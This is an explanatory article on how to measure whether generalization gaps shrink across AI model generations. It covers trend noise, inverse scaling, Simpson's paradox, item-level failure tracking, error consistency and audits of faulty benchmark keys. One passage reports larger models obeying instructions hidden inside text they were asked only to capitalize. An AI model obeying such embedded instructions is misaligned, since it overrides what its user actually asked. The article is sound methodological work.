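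## Reading a trend from a few models

A tester with three or more generations can look for a trend in their gaps, but a steady fall across a few models can easily happen by chance. Suppose three generations have the same true gap, and their measured gaps differ only because of random errors of the same typical size. The three measurements are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and one of these is a steady fall, so the gap will seem to shrink with every release one time in six. The chance is one in 24 with four generations and one in 120 with five.

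Measuring the gap on several tests makes a steady fall more likely to appear by chance. If there is no real trend and a tester measures three generations on four shifted tests with independent errors, at least one test will show a steady fall 52% of the time. A good fit to a straight line is also weak evidence. With three generations and normally distributed errors, a line explains more than 80% of the variation about 30% of the time, even if there is no trend.

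The order can also hide a real trend. Suppose the gap truly falls by 2 points per generation, each test has 1,000 items and all accuracies are near 80%. If the errors are independent, three measured gaps fall in order only about 58% of the time. The size of the change and its interval are more informative than the order. Adding a middle generation doesn't narrow that interval, because the slope of the best-fitting line through three equally spaced generations is half the difference between the first and last gaps, whatever the middle gap is.

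### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Even an accurately measured trend can reverse. The best-known example began with a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 submissions and the 11 winning tasks. Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the pattern wasn't specific to one series. Paid workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in a sample from each task.

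One task asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with the familiar "fonder". Another task adds "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a model has to choose whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the PaLM models grew, accuracy still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six (U-shaped scaling), and rose throughout on one. Extending the earlier trend lines to PaLM's size would have given the wrong direction on many of the tasks.

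Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". A small model can't process the beagle question and answers at random. A medium-sized one can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it scores below chance. A large one accounts for the "not" and answers correctly. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

If it is right, it matters for generalization gaps, because the negated questions could serve as a shifted test. Suppose three generations get 55%, 80% and 95% of ordinary questions right and 50%, 25% and 90% of negated ones. The gap goes from 5 points to 55 and back to 5. Someone who tested only the first two generations would report a widening gap, and someone who tested only the last two would report that it had nearly closed.

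McKenzie and colleagues had reservations about the reversals. On three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the quotes and the negated questions, the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones. On another task, about whether a bet was sensible, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then jumped to 100% for GPT-4, but McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as the earlier models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest. Each of their curves covers only four model sizes, and four random numbers form a U a quarter of the time.

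Trends can also reverse for the worse. In one contest task, a model has to capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions they contain. Performance improved with training compute up to a point and then declined, apparently because the models had become good enough at following instructions to obey the ones in the sentences. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. On another task, they saw accuracy change direction several times during a single training run.

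In an earlier result, the gap itself grew. Larger versions of Codex, a code-writing model from 2021, wrote more correct programs than smaller versions did when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the improvement was even greater when the prompt had no bugs.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

By 2025, some of the contest tasks had become easy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. All three models scored above 98% on a logic task where scores in many older model series had fallen from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as model size increased. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. But the tasks had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them.

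Gema and colleagues then wrote new tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, while o3's stayed fairly stable when the team varied its reasoning setting.

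Whether longer reasoning helped or hurt accuracy sometimes depended on how the team varied the length. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 did better when the prompt requested more reasoning. But when the team collected five answers to each puzzle and ranked them by length, the longer ones were less accurate. A model may write more because it is already stuck, so the second method can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. These models are now more than a year old.

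Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks, using 19 models that process pictures and text. They compared models within four families on groups of similar questions. The smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. When they compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, this happened in 9 of 666. Larger models usually did better, but scores often zigzagged as model size increased. The InternVL3.5 family's scores on questions about the mechanics of materials are an extreme case.

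| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 30B | 38B | 241B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 31.0% | 51.7% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 27.6% |

A tester with only the 2B, 4B and 8B models would see a steady fall, while one with only the 8B, 14B and 38B models would see a steady rise. The percentages are consistent with a 29-question test, which would give each score a standard error of up to 9 points, so much of the variation between models may be noise.

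### The way a model is used can set the direction

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models are better at new combinations of familiar parts. The models had to translate requests such as "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team" into a formal language. The researchers prepared them in three ways: fine-tuning all their weights, training only a small set of extra values (prompt tuning), or putting examples in the prompt (in-context learning).

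| Method | Models | Accuracy on new combinations as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | T5, 60 million to 11 billion parameters; PaLM, 8 and 62 billion | Flat or falling, except on CFQ |
| Prompt tuning | T5, 60 million to 11 billion | More favourable trend than with fine-tuning |
| In-context learning | PaLM, 8 to 540 billion | Rising, but mostly below smaller fine-tuned models |

After fine-tuning, larger models were more likely to stick to patterns from the training examples. Given the request above, the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team's members, but the largest created an event titled "Team Meeting".

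The cleanest comparison is between the first two methods on T5, because both used the same five models. In-context learning used only PaLM, so some of its rising trend may come from the model family or the larger sizes. The results are also accuracies on shifted tests, not gaps. Even so, a tester who fine-tunes the old generation and prompts the new one could mistake the effect of changing methods for a trend across generations.

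Prompts can also change the direction of a trend. Adding one worked example made scaling flat or U-shaped on all four tasks where it was still inverse for PaLM. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that asking for brief answers turned a 13.1-point lead for small models on GSM8K into a 7.7-point lead for large ones. This is weak evidence, since it comes from at most 13 problems, which Hakim selected because small models had done better on them. Some of the small models' lead would probably have disappeared with any new prompt.

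### Which models to put in the series

Testers can build a series in three ways, and each answers a different question.

| Series | Roughly fixed | What the trend shows |
|---|---|---|
| One size across releases | Number of parameters | Whether newer data and training methods narrow the gap at that size |
| Several sizes in one release | Data and training method | Whether larger models have a smaller gap |
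| The best model at each date | Nothing about the model | Whether the best available models have a smaller gap |

Comparing model sizes can give a different result from comparing generations, as it did for the Gemma models that Xu and colleagues tested. The odds ratio fell from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 at the same size but hardly changed across three sizes of Gemma 3, so a tester who compared sizes instead of generations would have missed the improvement.

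Model size is ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. One Qwen3-VL model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. In Saxena and colleagues' study, it scored 60% on a jigsaw task, while a 4-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters scored 84%. Models of different sizes in the same release may also differ in training data and in the part that processes images.

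Choosing the best model at each date can create a trend by itself. Suppose a tester picks the model with the highest score on a standard test of 1,000 items, and all the candidates have a true accuracy of 80%. With two candidates, the winner's score is on average 0.7 points too high, and with ten it is 1.9 points too high. The winner's score on the shifted test isn't inflated in this way if its errors are independent of those on the standard test. As more developers release models and the number of candidates grows from two to ten, the gap would seem to widen by 1.2 points without any real change. Picking the winner on a separate set of items avoids this.

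Developers rarely disclose the size of commercial models, so testers often have to match them by tier, such as flagship or small. This matching can change the apparent trend. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and measured how unusual each model's answers were. Although this isn't a generalization gap, choosing a series of models poses the same problem. Within six developers' lines, newer releases tended to give more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27, p = 0.042). When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42). Without Claude it was −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh warns that this exclusion came after seeing the data.

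### How pooling families can reverse a trend

Parikh analysed each developer's line separately because pooling them could create a trend if newer releases came from different developers than older ones. An invented example with two families shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the average gap and the number of models tested.

| Year | Family A | Family B | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
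| 2024 | 10 points (8 models) | 20 points (2 models) | 12.0 points |
| 2025 | 9 points (5 models) | 18 points (5 models) | 13.5 points |
| 2026 | 8 points (2 models) | 16 points (8 models) | 14.4 points |

The gap shrinks in both families, but the average over all models grows because family B, which has the larger gap, makes up more of the sample each year. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces his work on it to 1951. Pooling can also make unchanged gaps appear to shrink. If family A's gap stayed at 10 points and family B's at 20 while the sample went from two A and eight B models to eight A and two B, the pooled gap would fall from 18 points to 12.

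The remedy is to calculate the change within each family first and then average the changes. In the table, the gap narrowed by 2 points in family A and 4 in family B, an average of 3. With many releases, testers can fit

gap = a(family) + b · generation

where each family has its own starting level a and all share the slope b.

### What a claim about a trend needs

A claim that the gap is shrinking in general needs evidence from several model families, because one developer's progress may reflect a change that others didn't make. If each of six families were equally likely to improve or get worse, all six would improve 1.6% of the time, but at least four would improve 34% of the time.

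The confidence interval for the trend should account for variation between model families. Suppose the gap narrows by an average of 3 points across six families, with a standard deviation of 4 points between them. The 95% interval then runs from a widening of 1.2 points to a narrowing of 7.2, so the data don't establish a general trend. Adding items to each test would reduce only the part of that variation that comes from sampling error.

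Before seeing the results, testers should also decide what will count as a trend. Gema and colleagues counted a rise or fall in accuracy only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. They labelled smaller changes "flat" and larger changes with overlapping intervals "noisy". A rule for gaps should also specify the models, the shifted tests and the scale.

Finally, a trend should predict results for models that were not used to fit it. A simple check is to refit the trend with one model left out at a time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) did this for the tendency of small models to repeat a failed action. A line fitted to six models predicted that the tendency would disappear at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and the paper argues against relying on the 37.6 billion figure.

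Predicting later releases is a harder test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of training compute. They fitted these limits to earlier generations and checked them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the limit differed from the intended share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so one fitted to older models would have underestimated the scores of newer ones.

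## Following single test items across generations

A reliable trend in the averages doesn't show which items a new model has learned to solve. To find out, testers can put each model's result on each item in one table. Suppose an old model fails 60 of 200 shifted items and its successor fails 40. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the table could show either of these patterns.

| | Repaired (only the old model fails) | Persistent (both fail) | New (only the new model fails) | Both succeed |
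|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 20 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Pattern B | 50 | 10 | 30 | 110 |

In pattern A, the new model solves everything the old one solved, and the 40 items that both models fail may share a cause that the developer hasn't fixed. In pattern B, the new model solves most of the items the old one failed, but it fails 30 of the 140 that the old one solved.

If every shifted item is a variant of a standard one, the table can also break down the gap. The gap is the share of pairs in which the model solves only the standard item, minus the share in which it solves only the shifted one. Two models could both have a 5-point gap, one with shares of 5% and 0% and the other with shares of 20% and 15%, but the second would be much less predictable.

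### Separating lasting failures from chance

If a model solves an item 50% of the time, two runs on that item will give different results 50% of the time. If it solves the item 90% of the time, two runs will still differ 18% of the time.

Pattern B could therefore be due to chance alone. If the old model has a 70% chance of solving each item and the new one has an 80% chance, one run of each gives on average 48 repaired, 12 persistent and 28 new failures. These numbers are close to those in pattern B, even though no item is harder for the new model.

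Unstable items are common. Turkel and colleagues gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of their 84 main game-building tasks, and about 45% of the model-task pairs produced both successes and failures. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts but had only a 39.4% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts.

Repeated sampling can separate lasting failures from unlucky ones:

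1. Run both models 16 times on every item under the same conditions, starting a new conversation each time and using the temperature that users will get.
2. Count an item as solved if the model gets it right at least 14 times, failed if it gets it right at most twice, and unstable otherwise.
3. Call a failure persistent only if both models fail the item by this rule. Call it repaired if the item goes from failed to solved, and new if it goes from solved to failed. Report all other items with an unstable result separately.

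An item that a model solves half the time has only a 0.2% chance of counting as failed under this rule. An item that it solves a quarter of the time has a 20% chance, so the model will still occasionally solve some items counted as failed. Using fewer attempts increases the risk of misclassification. With four attempts, a model will fail every attempt on about 6% of the items it can solve half the time.

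The rule excludes smaller changes, such as a rise from 2 successes to 10. To detect those, Turkel and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 16 attempts per model, a rise from 0 successes to 5 is significant (p = 0.04), but a rise from 0 to 4 is not (p = 0.10).

Testing every item separately will produce some false alarms. Turkel and colleagues simulated pairs of models with identical success rates on every task, and the test flagged an average of 0.6 tasks per pair. Among real pairs of the five leading models, the median was 17 flagged tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were only 0.1 points apart on average but differed significantly on 17 tasks, with 8 favouring one model and 9 the other.

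Average scores also hid differences between generations. The Claude, GPT and GLM families each gained about 6 points from an older model to a newer one, but the gains came on different kinds of work.

### New failures after an update

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls new failures "negative flips" and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test items. In pattern B, the rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

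In one study of well-known image networks, every update examined caused new failures. ResNet-152 makes far fewer errors on ImageNet than AlexNet, but it mislabels some pictures that AlexNet labels correctly, amounting to 3% of the test. Two copies of ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points, both scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the pictures. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause new failures on about 5% of the test without changing accuracy.

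Repeated sampling can't detect luck in training, because an image network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. A new failure may appear on every run and still have nothing to do with the new generation's design or data. If a developer can train the old model twice, the differences between the two copies show how many new failures to expect from luck alone.

A developer can also reduce new failures directly. Yan and colleagues trained a network to imitate its predecessor, especially on pictures that the predecessor got right. This cut new failures from 6.4% to 2.4% of the pictures, but the total error rate was about 30% with or without the imitation. Persistent failures rose from about 24% to 28% because the new network copied more of the old one's mistakes. A low rate of new failures helps people who rely on what the old model got right, but it isn't evidence of better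 generalization.

### Measuring whether two models fail the same items

Two accurate models agree on most items even if their mistakes are unrelated. If both are right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of items by chance and both wrong on another 1%. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a measure of agreement between human raters, corrects for this:

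expected = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, and "observed" is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail exactly the same items.

In both patterns above, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The observed agreement is 90% in pattern A and 60% in pattern B, so κ is 0.74 and −0.05. In pattern A, the new model's failures overlap with the old one's as much as the two accuracies allow, and κ is below 1 only because the accuracies differ. In pattern B, the two models' failures are unrelated. Retraining the same model can also give a κ below 1. It is about 0.69 for Yan and colleagues' two copies of ResNet-152.

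Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Networks agreed with each other even more than people did, and the highest κ, 0.79, was between two networks with very different designs. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. Newer designs had raised accuracy, but the networks still tended to misclassify the same pictures.

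Error consistency counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed CAPA, a measure that avoids this by using the probability each model assigns to each answer option. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

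If that pattern holds for newer releases, improvements by six developers are not six independent pieces of evidence, because their models may share the same weaknesses. Errors in the tests could also explain part of the pattern. Two models that answer every item correctly will both be marked wrong on exactly the items with wrong answer keys, which gives a κ of 1. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, but that doesn't rule out wrong keys as a cause.

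### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together. A common version adds one quantity, discrimination, to the model from educational testing in which the logit is ability minus difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 2 and a new generation raises ability from 1 to 2. With a discrimination of 1, the chance of success rises from 27% to 50%. With a discrimination of 3, it rises from 5% to 50%, so an item can seem to become solvable suddenly after an ordinary improvement in ability.

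Testers can estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each item from older models' results, estimate a new model's ability from its overall results, and then look for items on which it does much worse than predicted. Those items may reveal a weakness that the older models didn't have, or a fault in the test.

Turkel and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, but treat it as a rough diagnostic because they had only 13 models. Seven tasks with requirements that the prompt implied but didn't state separated strong models from weak ones especially well. For example, lights that turn on by time of day need a day-night cycle. The analysis assumed that a stronger model has a better chance on every task, so it couldn't identify tasks on which stronger models do worse.

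### Wrong answer keys

If 6% of the shifted items have wrong answer keys and the standard test has none, a perfect model scores 100% on the standard test and 94% on the shifted one, so the gap can never close. The table shows how the same fault affects imperfect models, assuming that the faulty items are of ordinary difficulty and that no mistaken answer matches a wrong key.

| True standard and shifted accuracy | True gap | Measured gap | True odds ratio | Measured odds ratio |
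|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 64% | 16 points | 19.8 points | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| 95%, 89.4% | 5.6 points | 11.0 points | 2.25 | 3.61 |
| 100%, 100% | 0 points | 6 points | not defined | not defined |

Wrong answer keys lower the newer models' scores more, because those models give more correct answers that are then marked wrong. In the first two rows, generalization seems to get worse on the odds scale, although the true odds ratio is constant.

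Faulty items also accumulate among the persistent failures. If 6% of the 200 items in pattern A have wrong answer keys, those 12 items could account for 12 of the 40 persistent failures. If a third generation failed only 15 items, 12 of those failures could come from faults in the test.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One contradictory GSM8K problem mentions ten cattle stalls and then shares new cows among "the twenty stalls".

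Of the 300 GSM8K problems checked, 26 were removed and one had its answer corrected, 9% in total, although the paper's introduction gives the error rate as 5%. After these corrections, the average number of mistakes per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. Similar checking reduced it from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of simple maths problems. On Winograd WSC, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of those failures were real mistakes by the models.

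Vendrow and colleagues used the real failures to find more general weaknesses. Some models named the first of two events when asked for the second. The researchers generated more questions of this kind, and three models failed over 85% of them. A June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes calculated correctly that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. These models are now old, but testers can use the same method on current ones by looking for a pattern in the persistent failures and writing new items to test it.

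### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't mention that name.

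The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 tasks, which the audit did not cover, have no faults. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, which the reviewers' findings exposed as leaks. When a newer model solves a faulty item that an earlier model failed, the change can therefore be a warning sign of leakage rather than evidence of progress.

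OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, which human reviewers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it failed no others. Removing the broken tasks could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

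FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems, also needed major corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full collection. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which matches both figures. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator backlist, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI has retested some older models on the corrected version, so testers can compare them fairly with newer ones.

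### Why auditing only the new model's failures biases the result

Checking only the items that the newest model fails leaves few items to check, but it removes faults that lower the new model's score while leaving faults that lower only the old model's score.

Suppose two equally good models each score 70% on a test of 200 items. Forty of the items have faulty tests that reject half of all correct solutions at random. Both models solve all 40 correctly, so each loses credit for 20 items, or 10 points, but not for the same 20. An audit of the new model's failures removes the 20 faulty items it lost credit for. The old model had also failed 10 of those, but it still fails 10 of the 20 faulty items that remain. The new model now scores 77.8% and the old one 72.2%, although neither is better.

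An audit of only the items a new model fails also misses lenient tests and wrong answer keys that happen to match the model's answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has this weakness because it selected tasks that o3 failed. But OpenAI used the audit to retire the benchmark, not to rescore models, so the bias doesn't undermine that decision.

For both the standard and the shifted test, a fairer audit covers every item that any compared model failed, without telling reviewers which model failed it. Testers should then apply each correction or removal to every generation. Vendrow and colleagues' method comes close, but they point out that it can miss a faulty question if all the models agree with its answer key. Reviewing a random sample of the items that every model passed helps estimate how many such faults remain.

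Turkel and colleagues ran a human-written solution to each task to find tests that were too strict, and an agent that did nothing to find tests that were too lenient. They dropped four tasks after these and other checks. The do-nothing agent still passed 5 of the remaining 113, which the team kept because those tasks show whether a model breaks something that already works. Every model failed the same six main tasks on every attempt, but the human-written solutions passed, so those six are probably real persistent failures.
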